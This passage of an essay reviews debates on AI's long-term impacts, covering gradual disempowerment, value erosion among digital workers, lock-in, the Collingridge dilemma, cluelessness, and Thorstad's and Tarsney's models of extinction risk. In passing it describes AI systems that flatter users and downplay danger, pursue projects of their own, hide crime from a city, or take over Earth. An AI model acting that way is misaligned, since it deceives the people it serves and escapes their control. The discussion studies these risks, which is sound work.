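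The two sides also define "aligned" differently, which explains part of their dispute about whether gradual disempowerment requires misaligned AI. If a system is aligned when it does what a particular entity wants, a tax ministry's AI could faithfully serve the ministry while no minister or citizen had any real influence over it. Someone who requires an aligned system to serve humanity as a whole would call that misalignment.

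*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also offers the most concrete version of the scenario it criticises. In this scenario, about 20 companies build leading AI models and hundreds more adapt them. The systems don't seek power, but they sometimes pursue worthless projects of their own, and people who tolerate this get ahead of those who don't. Users come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. They also adopt beliefs that justify their behaviour, such as that an AI's projects are as worthwhile as anyone else's. A sensible minority objects, but it uses less AI, so its share of the economy shrinks.

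This could happen while everyone got richer. If such projects made up 1% of the economy and grew by 10% a year while the rest grew by 5%, they would make up half the economy after about 99 years. The part that still served people would by then be about 125 times its original size, so few people would feel they were losing anything.

Slow problems give people more time to respond than a coup does, and people could use AI to help. The critical essay suggests that slightly misaligned AI may not last, because millions of systems working on alignment at over 100 times human speed would either solve it or be misaligned enough to hinder the work. But the policing example is a reason not to rely on waiting, because people who try to fix a problem late can look as if they caused it.

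Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. Historically, people who feared a new technology have organised, gone on strike, changed the law and sometimes fought. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can make customers withdraw their money and ruin a sound bank. He calls this a "social singularity". If he is right, a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, but the opposition could still fail, especially as strikes lose their force when companies no longer need workers.

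Some people also doubt that handing decisions to AI would be a loss. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to let well-aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake. This is reasonable if people can check that the AI is well aligned and can take the decisions back. If they can do neither, they would be betting everything on having got the alignment right.

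### When competition removes the minimum

Competition could also make the future much worse even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. Some writers call this value erosion.

Competition already makes people give up things they value. Employees sacrifice time with their families to get ahead, and countries buy weapons instead of improving schools. But biological workers need some minimum of wellbeing to survive and keep competing, which limits how much they can give up. Clarke and Whittlestone call this minimum a "floor", and they worry that it wouldn't exist for digital people.

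A digital person is a computer simulation of a person that lives in a virtual environment and is plausibly as conscious as anyone alive today. Hanson's ems are one version. Digital people wouldn't need food or sleep as biological people do, and they might be able to edit their own preferences.

Suppose a digital worker costs $1 an hour to run, and competition has pushed pay down to $1.05. A worker who spends a tenth of her time on music earns less than 95 cents an hour on average, so she can't pay for her own hardware. Even if nobody coerces her, she must either delete her love of music or stop running, a choice that colleagues who never liked music don't face. The same pressure applies to friendship, curiosity and anything else that doesn't earn money. Competition might also remove consciousness if it turned out to be an unnecessary expense.

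There are reasons to doubt that competition would completely eliminate traits like curiosity and friendship. They may make workers more productive, in which case competition would preserve them. A digital person who owned property could afford to play music indefinitely, though her share of the economy would shrink if others reinvested everything they earned. And nobody knows whether digital people are possible or would be conscious. Still, of the three ways to lose control, this is the only one that completely solving the alignment problem would do little to prevent, because every system in the example does exactly what its owner wants.

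A weaker version could affect biological people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts Kulveit and colleagues' point that cultures have always had to keep their members alive and economically productive, or lose out to cultures that did. Once AI does the work, a movement that encouraged people to stop having children, or even to die out, would no longer suffer economically for it. The essay still expects such movements to fail, because people have strong instincts to stay alive and would still have money to spend.

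Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits succeed. For example, a worldwide law might guarantee every digital worker paid time off. One country couldn't do this alone, because the work would move to countries with no such law. But an authority strong enough to enforce the rule everywhere could also enforce a bad rule everywhere, with no rival left to resist it. Protecting values from competition therefore increases the risk of locking in the wrong ones. A narrow treaty that set a minimum level of wellbeing and left everything else open would reduce this risk, although someone would still have to enforce it.

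### Is it just fear of the future?

In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Robin Hanson attributes much of the alarm about AI to prejudice against artificial minds and ordinary fear of change, which grows because nobody knows what future AIs will be like. People's descendants have always ended up with different values. A devout farmer from the year 1300 would be appalled by much of modern life, and people today would probably be appalled by the year 2700 even without advanced AI. Hanson sees AIs as another kind of descendant, whose values people will at least roughly choose.

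Readers of the essay disagreed about whether people really choose AI systems' values. One thought current technology was completely incapable of this. Another answered that GPT-4 was plainly much closer to what people wanted than the raw model had been before training on human feedback. Evidence from 2026 partly supports both views, since developers can shape how a model usually behaves but can't yet guarantee what it will do during a long task. Hanson's word "roughly" may be accurate for a chatbot, but that degree of control may not be enough for a system that runs a police force.

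A reader also pointed out that Hanson equates one common worry with the fear of "foom" (AI suddenly improving itself and taking over), though many people worried about AI expect something slower. Gradual disempowerment and value erosion don't require a sudden jump, so doubts about foom don't apply to them.

An AI's values could end up much further from ours than our children's do, because children inherit human bodies and emotions. Even a generation that rejects its parents' religion still feels pain, hunger and affection, while an AI might feel none of these. Past changes in values also took generations, which gave each generation time to argue with the next, whereas AI might change within years.

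The fact that people today are glad their values differ from those of 1300 is weak evidence that the change was good, because they are judging it by the values it produced. The inhabitants of almost any future would approve of the changes that led to it by the same test, including digital workers who had edited out their love of music. How the values changed matters more. If people gave up a belief because they heard better arguments, that is some reason to trust the result, but a belief that disappeared because its holders couldn't pay for their hardware may have been sound.

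Hanson's argument is most effective against people who object to any large change in values. To be consistent, they would have to restrict changes in human culture as well as AI, which would require the kind of worldwide authority that makes lock-in possible. These restrictions would also preserve the values of 2026, along with any moral mistakes nobody has noticed yet.

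## The argument for attending to long-term impacts now

Someone could accept that AI might alter science, war, power, knowledge and values for centuries and still see no reason to do anything about it today. The case for acting now rests on five premises:

1. AI may have very large effects.
2. Some of these effects could last for many generations.
3. What people do now can change which effects occur.
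4. People are currently doing too little about this.
5. The stakes justify the cost of doing more.

Supporters often give a shorter version of the argument, which Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, breaks into three claims: that effects on future generations matter most, that technology will make the future very different, and that AI will probably cause especially large changes. He thinks much of this is right, but it doesn't follow that anyone should work on AI. An asteroid too large to deflect would also change the future enormously, but nobody would have a reason to spend a career on it. The third of the five premises in the full argument fills this gap, and it is the hardest to defend.

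### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can stay in control of, and that its transformative effects will take decades. After researchers invent a method, it changes little until companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides of the same title use software as an example. Language models came first, then AI code editors, then individuals who make simple apps, and software tailored to each person would come last.

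Better AI doesn't remove the delays in the later stages. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which the pair published in September 2025, notes that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the costs are well known. It also reports that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

This objection to the first premise is mostly about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI's effects to be small, and Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) compares their scale to that of the Industrial Revolution. But their view still weakens the case for urgent action, because a transformation that takes fifty years gives people far more time to notice and fix problems than one that takes five.

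Others expect AI to move faster. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe writes that AI will probably transform politics and the economy more quickly than most general-purpose technologies have. He also thinks workers and liberal institutions may have done well over the past two centuries only because new technologies depended on them, and that this could change. By November 2026, the blogger Zvi thought superintelligent AI researchers could arrive within a year if trends continued, though he added in *AI #195* that they might not.

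The 2026 evidence shows rapid progress in what AI can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't mean Anthropic makes progress eight times as fast, because when code is easy to produce, some of it is code that nobody much needs. The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe should also be shortest at AI companies. Anthropic says AI can't yet design and build its own successor without human help.

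Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. This is consistent, but it makes their view hard to test. Two of their predictions are easier to check. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first prediction seems to have held so far, since AI reportedly still trails the best professional forecasters. The second looks more doubtful, because AI has increased donations about three times as much as professional canvassers did. Giving part of a bonus to charity may not count as acting against one's interests, but their view would hardly lead one to expect this result.

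Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan called their framework correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, though he isn't very worried about one. Their *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay that argues from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration, which nobody has settled.

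A second weakness is that a catastrophe could come quickly even while the economy changes slowly, because slow adoption delays a hospital that wants to use AI but not a criminal who wants to attack the hospital. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow adoption doesn't delay such attackers, but they argue that societies can become more resilient to misuse and that the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

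Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) objects that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that less sweeping remedies will do. It also accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The objection is stronger against drastic remedies than against the first premise, which is only that AI *may* have very large effects and which even the sceptics seem to accept.

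### Would the effects last?

Garfinkel doubts the second premise too. He can think of few decisions that have fixed anything in place for centuries, apart from some choices about the major religions, and even fewer where people could have predicted which option would turn out well. In 2018 he thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely any time soon, even if progress was rapid.

The main reply is that AI could remove causes of change that no earlier ruler could escape, such as death and disloyal soldiers.

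Garfinkel also points out that it's hard to know what anyone should want to lock in, because a rule that works well today might work badly in a very different world. This is a good objection to trying to lock in one's own values. It is much weaker against trying to prevent lock-in, because someone can oppose a permanent world dictatorship without knowing which constitution would suit the year 2500.

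### What could anyone have done in 1780?

*Leverage* is the degree to which people acting now can change which long-term outcome occurs. Garfinkel asks what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go well in a way that would predictably benefit the world today. He might have guessed that steam engines and factories would transform his country, and he could have campaigned for shorter working hours, which would have helped workers at the time. But it's hard to name anything he could have done that would have *foreseeably* improved the 21st century. Garfinkel thinks the same is true of people who worked on electricity, steel or the wheel when these were new.

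The importance of a change therefore doesn't show that people should work on it. If AI matters 1,000 times as much as another issue, but people have one ten-thousandth as much influence over its long-term effects, they would do ten times as much good by working on the other issue.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the Industrial Revolution. They think that people at its start could usefully have considered what an industrial world would be like and how to prepare for it, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. For the same reason, they decline to look further ahead than their own scenario.

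One reply is that societies have steered powerful technologies before. Khan's *Slippery slop* (2026), a newspaper article by the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gives railways and nuclear energy as examples of technologies that America successfully built and regulated. These examples show that people can steer a technology, which is only part of what the third premise requires. A law that makes trains safer for fifty years isn't evidence that anyone can foresee a law's effects after 250 years.

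Another reply is that the Englishman could not have made an outcome last. Even if he had designed a perfect factory law, a later parliament could have repealed it. If AI lets a government entrench itself, a few decisions in the 2030s might matter for longer than any decision in 1780 could have. This difference is real, but it makes the third premise depend on the second. Anyone who doubts that AI can make institutions last will also doubt that people today have unusual leverage.

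A commenter on *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* wondered how accelerating change would affect the comparison. The Englishman would have had to look 250 years ahead, but if AI caused a similar amount of change in 25 years, someone starting a career now could see most of the results and adjust. Faster change would also leave less time for each adjustment, however, so it's unclear whether acceleration would increase leverage overall.

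Despite his objection, Garfinkel was "fairly optimistic" about AI safety and governance, because no other area offered much assurance of a long-term impact either, and AI at least had some plausible routes to one. He didn't conclude that people should stop working on AI, and his objection is best read as a reason to commit less to that work.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is a reason not to wait until AI's long-term impacts are clear. A technology is easiest to change while its effects are still hard to predict. By the time people know the effects, so many businesses, laws and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city could easily have limited cars, but few people foresaw smog and suburban sprawl. By 1970 both were obvious, but the roads and suburbs already existed.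 Clarke and Whittlestone add that a catastrophe may already have happened by the time a technology's effects are clear.

The dilemma answers only half of Garfinkel's objection. It gives people a reason not to wait, but it also implies that those who act early don't know what they are doing. A simple model with invented numbers shows the trade-off between acting early and waiting to learn more. Suppose people can push a technology in one of two directions, and a successful push is worth 1 in the better direction and −1 in the worse one.

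| When people push | Chance they choose the better direction | Chance the push succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 55% | 80% | 0.08 |
| Midway | 75% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Late | 95% | 5% | 0.045 |
| Late, but earlier work kept the technology easy to change | 95% | 40% | 0.36 |

On these numbers, acting midway is better than acting early or late. The option in the last row does best, and it doesn't require people who act early to predict the technology's effects, only to know that they might later want to change course. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct.

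In the example of the city whose AI police system hides crime, the mayor could have kept enough trained officers to run the force without it, which would have been useful whatever went wrong with the system. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that policymakers prepare to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw, instead of relying on predictions. So this part of the third premise doesn't depend on expecting superintelligence.

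Staying flexible has drawbacks. A city that pays for officers it rarely uses has less money for everything else, and a company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that doesn't. Flexibility also can't help if the first sign of trouble is a catastrophe.

It's hard to tell how far along AI is. People know much more about how it can go wrong than they did in 2018, and most countries could still function without it, which they couldn't do without electricity. This is some reason to think the world is closer to the second row than to the first or third. If so, leverage is probably higher now than when Garfinkel gave his talk, though his doubts about effects centuries away still apply.

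### Is the problem still neglected?

In 2018, Garfinkel thought that probably fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI safety or governance with very long-term impacts in mind. About 5% of the grants from Open Philanthropy, the leading funder in the area, targeted risks from AI. With so few people involved, one more could plausibly make a big difference.

The long-term impacts of advanced AI no longer lack attention. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports a warning from Meta's chief AI officer that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. It also reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development. The presidents of the United States and China have also discussed the subject.

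This could greatly weaken the fourth premise, even if the risks are as serious as ever. If each doubling of the number of researchers produces the same amount of progress, one extra researcher in a field of 10,000 adds only about a hundredth as much as one in a field of 100.

In September 2026, Parekh wrote in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that governments had so far responded mostly by debating, drafting and waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose extraordinary restrictions on AI, also complain that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Khan argues that laws on defective products, negligence and consumer protection already apply to AI companies, and that officials should enforce them immediately. Their agreement that governments are doing too little is more persuasive because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it.

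The new attention is also uneven. Hinton's warning is about the next year, and much of the alarm concerns losing control of superintelligent AI. Other pathways get less attention. When Clarke and Whittlestone looked in 2022, they found little research on how AI could help rivals cooperate or reduce inequality in a lasting way. Many people now warn the public about superintelligence, but probably far fewer are working out how two rival states could check each other's military AI. The fourth premise is therefore still plausible, but it needs a separate defence for each pathway.

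### Stakes that include future generations

The fifth premise has two versions, which differ in whose interests they count. The first counts everyone who might ever live. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that an existential catastrophe would not only harm the people alive at the time but also destroy humanity's whole future. Greaves and MacAskill argue that so many people could live in the future that even a small change in their prospects can outweigh large benefits today.

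Suppose 100 trillion people will live after us if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.99%, then adds 10 billion future lives in expectation. On this view, almost any affordable reduction in the risk is worth its cost, and lock-in matters for the same reason as extinction. The argument only works if future people count about as much as present people and if anyone can tell which actions help them, and critics dispute both.

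### Stakes that count only people alive today

The second version avoids these disputes. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), argue that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis governments already use for road safety and pollution would justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they spend now. Their argument doesn't require anyone to care about the far future.

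Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, nearly everyone, within the next few years. A programme that cut the chance of this by 0.01 percentage points would save 8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 lives in expectation. If it cost $80 billion, that would be $100,000 per life. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their standard the programme's benefits would far exceed its cost.

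The programme would be worthwhile even for a government that cared only about its own citizens. About 340 million people live in the United States, so the programme would save 34,000 of them in expectation. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $340 billion, more than four times the cost.

Nobody can measure a change of 0.01 percentage points, however. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since 2024 that estimates of AI's existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. A defender can answer that the exact figure hardly matters, because the United States would break even if the programme cut the risk by only about 0.0024 percentage points. But almost any programme would pass such a low threshold if people simply assumed that it helped a little, and one that accidentally raised the risk by 0.01 percentage points would cause 800,000 deaths in expectation. Although the calculation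 shows that small reductions are very valuable, it can't show which programmes produce them.

Reducing the risk of extinction may also cause deaths, as well as cost money. Suppose a one-year pause in AI development cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points but delayed medical advances that would have saved 2 million lives. Among people alive today, the pause would cause 1.2 million more deaths than it prevented. Someone who also counted 100 trillion future people would favour the pause, because it would delay the medical advances by only a year, while extinction would be permanent. So the two versions can support different policies, even on extinction.

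They differ much more about lock-in:

| Outcome prevented | Value if only people alive today count | Value if future generations count |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills nearly everyone in 2035 | Very large | Far larger |
| World dictatorship from 2040 to 2140 | Large | Larger |
| World dictatorship from 2040 to 12,040 | About the same as the row above | Far larger |
| World dictatorship that begins in 2126 | Almost nothing | Very large |

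A child born in 2026 would be 100 in 2126, so hardly anyone alive today would live under a dictatorship that began then. If it began in 2040, billions of people alive today would live under it, but most would be dead by 2110, and it would make no difference to them whether the regime lasted another thirty years or ten thousand. The second version of the argument therefore does not depend on the premise that some effects last. It gives people a good reason to prevent near-term catastrophes, including some that would also ruin the far future, but little reason to care whether a regime is permanent.

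The date of a catastrophe matters for the same reason. If one killed nearly everyone in 2100, when a billion of the people alive today were still living, the same cut in risk would save only 100,000 of them, and most would have few years left to live.

Shulman and Thornley recognise that some measures would do little for people alive today, such as a refuge that would help a few survivors rebuild civilisation after a disaster. They think voters might still pay a modest amount for such measures, because many people care somewhat about their descendants. That amount could fund a few refuges, and perhaps some research on preventing a dictatorship in 2126. Justifying large sacrifices for that research would require giving much more weight to people who don't exist yet.

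## Objections about predicting and valuing the far future

Critics of giving much more weight to people who don't exist yet make three kinds of objection. They say that nobody can tell which actions would help those people, that the far future is worth less than the enormous number of possible future people implies, or that the outlook is morally or politically harmful.

### Nearly all consequences are invisible

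In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have almost no idea whether an action's consequences will be good or bad overall, because they can foresee so few of them. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old woman across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, does different things and has different descendants. These effects very probably matter more than the benefit to the woman.

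Greaves argues that such effects grow, because each changed child changes the lives of others. Some philosophers have hoped that the effects would fade instead. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If an action has 100 independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the total will be about 8 away from zero on average. With 10,000 effects, it will be about 80 away.

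Greaves nevertheless thinks this kind of cluelessness is harmless. You have no reason to think that helping the woman is more likely to produce a future tyrant than walking past her. The two possibilities therefore balance in your expectations, even though they won't balance in fact, so you can decide based on the effects you can foresee.

Lenman objected that this relies on a faulty principle, that possibilities deserve equal probability whenever we have no evidence favouring one of them. Suppose you know only that a book's cover is a single colour. The principle seems to give a 1/2 chance that it's red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a 1/10 chance if you list ten colours. According to the online article *The Cluelessness Objection*, Greaves replies that a restricted version of the principle is clearly justified in simple cases, whatever is wrong with the general one. That seems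 right, since it would be bizarre to be 90% confident that helping the woman leads to the tyrant.

She is more worried about *complex* cluelessness, where there are reasons to think one option is systematically better for the long run and different reasons to think it's worse. Many decisions about AI are like this. A law that slows down the most careful AI company gives its researchers more time for testing, but it might let a careless rival take the lead. Because these reasons aren't symmetrical, nobody can just assume the odds are 50–50. If the law has somewhere between a 45% and 55% chance of helping, and will either save a billion lives or cause a billion deaths, its expected effect ranges from 100 million lives lost to 100 million saved.

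Philosophers disagree about how far the problem extends. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make even ordinary choices troubling. By contrast, Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences. For example, a society that can replace its leaders will probably correct more of its mistakes, whatever those turn out to be. This reasoning is better at supporting broad policies than at settling whether a particular AI law will help.

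### Events that cancel an effect

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to measure how much unpredictability matters. He considers actions that aim to put the world into a better state that then lasts, such as continued human survival. His model includes "exogenous nullifying events", after which it no longer matters whether the action succeeded. For example, if someone prevents human extinction in 2500 but another disaster would kill everyone in 5000, the benefit ends then. It also ends once a new intelligent species would have evolved to replace us.

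If such events happen at a constant yearly rate *r*, the difference lasts 1/*r* years on average, just as a regime with a constant yearly risk of collapse does. Tarsney uses this to compare two ways to spend $1 million:

1. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life.
2. For preventing extinction, he assumes that if humanity spent *all* its resources on survival for 1,000 years, its chance of surviving those years would rise by one percentage point. The share that $1 million can buy raises the chance by about 2 in 100 trillion.
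3. If people stay on Earth and enjoy 6 billion years of healthy life every year, that tiny chance is worth 0.00012 healthy years for each year the effect lasts.
4. The effect would therefore have to last about 83 million years to match the public health programmes.

He deliberately chose figures that make things hard for longtermism, and the result changes greatly with other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Preventing extinction does more good if the yearly chance of a cancelling event is below |
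|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth, cautious figures | 1 in 83 million |
| Humanity settles other stars, cautious figures | 1 in 7,400 |
| Humanity stays in the solar system, more favourable figures | 1 in 170 |

In the last row, $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system supports 100 times as much value as Earth does today. The second row is less demanding than the first because the number of stars people can reach grows roughly with the cube of the distance they travel.

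Nobody knows which row is right, but Tarsney shows that this uncertainty favours the longtermist. If someone gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that humanity will settle other stars and, if it does, a 1-in-1,000 chance that cancelling events will happen less than once in a million years, preventing extinction is still worth at least 47 times as much as public health. But nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance. Philosophers call such reasoning "Pascalian", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies religious belief, and many distrust it. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people willing to act on tiny probabilities of vast benefits, but may not be for others.

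### Schwitzgebel and the billion-year future

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raised a broader objection in a 2022 blog post. He argued that if humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every century, its chance of surviving a million years is practically zero (less than 1 in 10^43). *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) calls his objections interesting but ultimately unpersuasive. One weakness is that the calculation assumes the risk will never fall. If there is even a 1% chance that it soon drops to almost nothing, the chance of surviving a million years is close to 1%.

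Schwitzgebel has since argued that people should give no weight to what they expect to happen a billion years from now, because it's too easy to invent opposite stories about it. In one of his examples, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone but otherwise scares the survivors into being more careful. If their caution cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. He uses this story because it seems no less plausible than the ones longtermists tell, not to recommend nuclear war.

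It seems less plausible, however, because it requires people to remember a lesson for 10,000 years, and the lessons of the First World War didn't prevent a second one 21 years later. So evidence can sometimes separate plausible stories from implausible ones, though there is much less evidence about the next billion years than about the next hundred.

Schwitzgebel challenges the use of trillions of distant lives to outweigh everything else, but he supports longtermists' practical suggestions for the next several hundred years. If the far future begins in 2126, his objection leaves most of the case for studying AI's long-term impacts intact.

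### Would AI lock-in escape these objections?

Tarsney suspects that the effects of reforming values and institutions don't last as long as those of preventing extinction, because people can more easily undo such reforms or achieve them later. Lock-in would be an exception, since AI could remove the usual causes of change. Lock-in would also reduce simple cluelessness, because people can oppose a permanent dictatorship without predicting the far future in detail.

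Preventing a long-lasting dictatorship has a long-lasting effect only if the alternative also lasts. Suppose a dictatorship has a 0.01% chance of ending each year, and a free society has a 1% chance each year of becoming that same dictatorship. Either event would cancel the effect of preventing the dictatorship in 2040, so the combined rate is 1.01% a year and the effect lasts only about 99 years on average. If the free society could cut its own yearly risk to 0.01%, the average would rise to 5,000 years. Stopping one power grab is therefore much less valuable than stopping it and also making the next one harder.

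The argument from lock-in also depends on speculative assumptions. AI must be able to enforce goals reliably for centuries, some group must gain enough control to use it that way, and the resulting order must survive unforeseen events. Someone who gives each of these a 30% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give lock-in about a 3% chance. That estimate is speculative, but the probability is not tiny enough to make the argument Pascalian, and people buy insurance against less likely disasters. The chance that one person's work makes the difference is far smaller, but people also vote when a single vote is very unlikely to decide the election.

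Complex cluelessness remains, because people still have to work out which policies make lock-in less likely. But that question is about the next few decades, so researchers can gather some evidence on it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) argues that being hard to predict doesn't make something impossible to prepare for. That's true, but preparing for the wrong thing can do harm, as a law would if it handed the lead to a careless company.

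The lock-in argument also applies to fewer decisions than longtermists sometimes suggest. In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that a longtermist cause can be a good choice for a philanthropist who is free to support any cause, but he thinks such cases are much rarer among other kinds of decisions. A council's choice of library software almost certainly won't affect the next thousand years, though a government's decision about whether its military AI must obey the law might.

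### What if every century is equally dangerous?

Even if people knew how to reduce the risk of extinction, doing so might not have astronomical value. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, begins with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Let *W* be the expected value of the whole future. Humanity has a 1 − *r* chance of surviving this century, in which case it gains *v* and then faces exactly the same prospects again. So

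*W* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *W*)

which gives

*W* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Suppose someone removes this century's risk but can't change any later risk. Humanity is then certain to gain *v* and still has prospects worth *W* afterwards, for a total of *v* + *W*. The improvement is *v*, one century's worth of value, however high the risk was.

| Risk per century | Value of the future, *W* | Value at stake if humanity dies out this century, *v* + *W* | Gain from removing this century's risk |
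|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4*v* | 5*v* | 20% of 5*v* = *v* |
| 1% | 99*v* | 100*v* | 1% of 100*v* = *v* |
| 0.1% | 999*v* | 1,000*v* | 0.1% of 1,000*v* = *v* |

On this model, a very high risk of extinction is not a reason to think that reducing the risk has astronomical value, though people who warn of such a risk often treat it as one. A higher risk makes extinction more likely this century, but it also means that humanity would probably die out soon anyway, and the two effects cancel exactly when the risk is cut by a given proportion. If the cut is instead a fixed size, such as 0.1 percentage points, a higher risk makes it *less* valuable. The cut is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005*v* when it is 20%.

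The model also shrinks the benefit of the $80 billion programme that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Under a constant 20% risk, with 10 billion people alive at any time, the programme adds only about 500 million years of life, or roughly 7 million lives of 70 years, instead of 10 billion lives. At $160 per year of life, it is still excellent value by the standards governments use and well worth funding. But that is slightly worse than the $100 per healthy year in Tarsney's estimate for public health, so the programme no longer outweighs everything else.

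### Changing the model

*High risk, low reward* also tests more generous assumptions. One is that later centuries will be better or more populous. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth (from 20% to 18%, for example) is worth 4.5*v* when the risk is 20% and 49,950*v* when it is 0.2%. Growth can therefore make reducing risk astronomically valuable, but mainly for people who already think the risk is low. Another assumption is that the reduction is permanent. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth in *every* century is worth only about 0.56*v*.

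The assumption that makes the most difference is that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad follows the astronomer Carl Sagan in calling the high-risk period the "time of perils". The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during that period.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
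|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% daily chance of dying. She should do everything she can to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy herself.

The astronomical case therefore needs the danger to be both short and followed by great safety. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and doubts all of them:

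- Humanity may become wiser. But he finds this argument thin on detail, and familiar trends such as declining prejudice seem far too weak. Uniting the world would at most make each large country care about twenty times as many people as it does now.
- Richer societies may buy more safety. As people get richer, an extra television matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that they should spend more on reducing risk. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology more than from consumption, and that each country would rather let others pay. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.
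- People may settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with a total of 1 in 6. A hostile AI that had taken over Earth could probably reach Mars as well.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every risk. The omission matters because AI is one of the main reasons people expect both unusual danger now and unusual safety later. But the fourth reason is uncomfortable for longtermists, because a power that could hold extinction risk at 0.01% per century would probably be very hard to remove, and humanity might then gain safety through the lock-in that many of them fear. AI could also make people safer without a single power in control, for example by speeding up vaccine development,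 though it would have to help defenders more than attackers for a very long time.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, replies differently. It quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. If so, longtermists don't have to rely on tiny probabilities. On the table's figures, someone who is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20%, but gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, should value the 10% cut at about 1.7*v* instead of 0.1*v*.

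This reply is good but not decisive. The 1% credence still needs an argument, since a claim doesn't deserve that much credence just because nobody has refuted it. And 1.7*v* is far from astronomical. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that correcting three common errors brings the value of reducing risk well below leading estimates. Thorstad's results refute the claim that a high risk of extinction *by itself* makes reducing that risk astronomically valuable, but they don't show that the risk will stay high.

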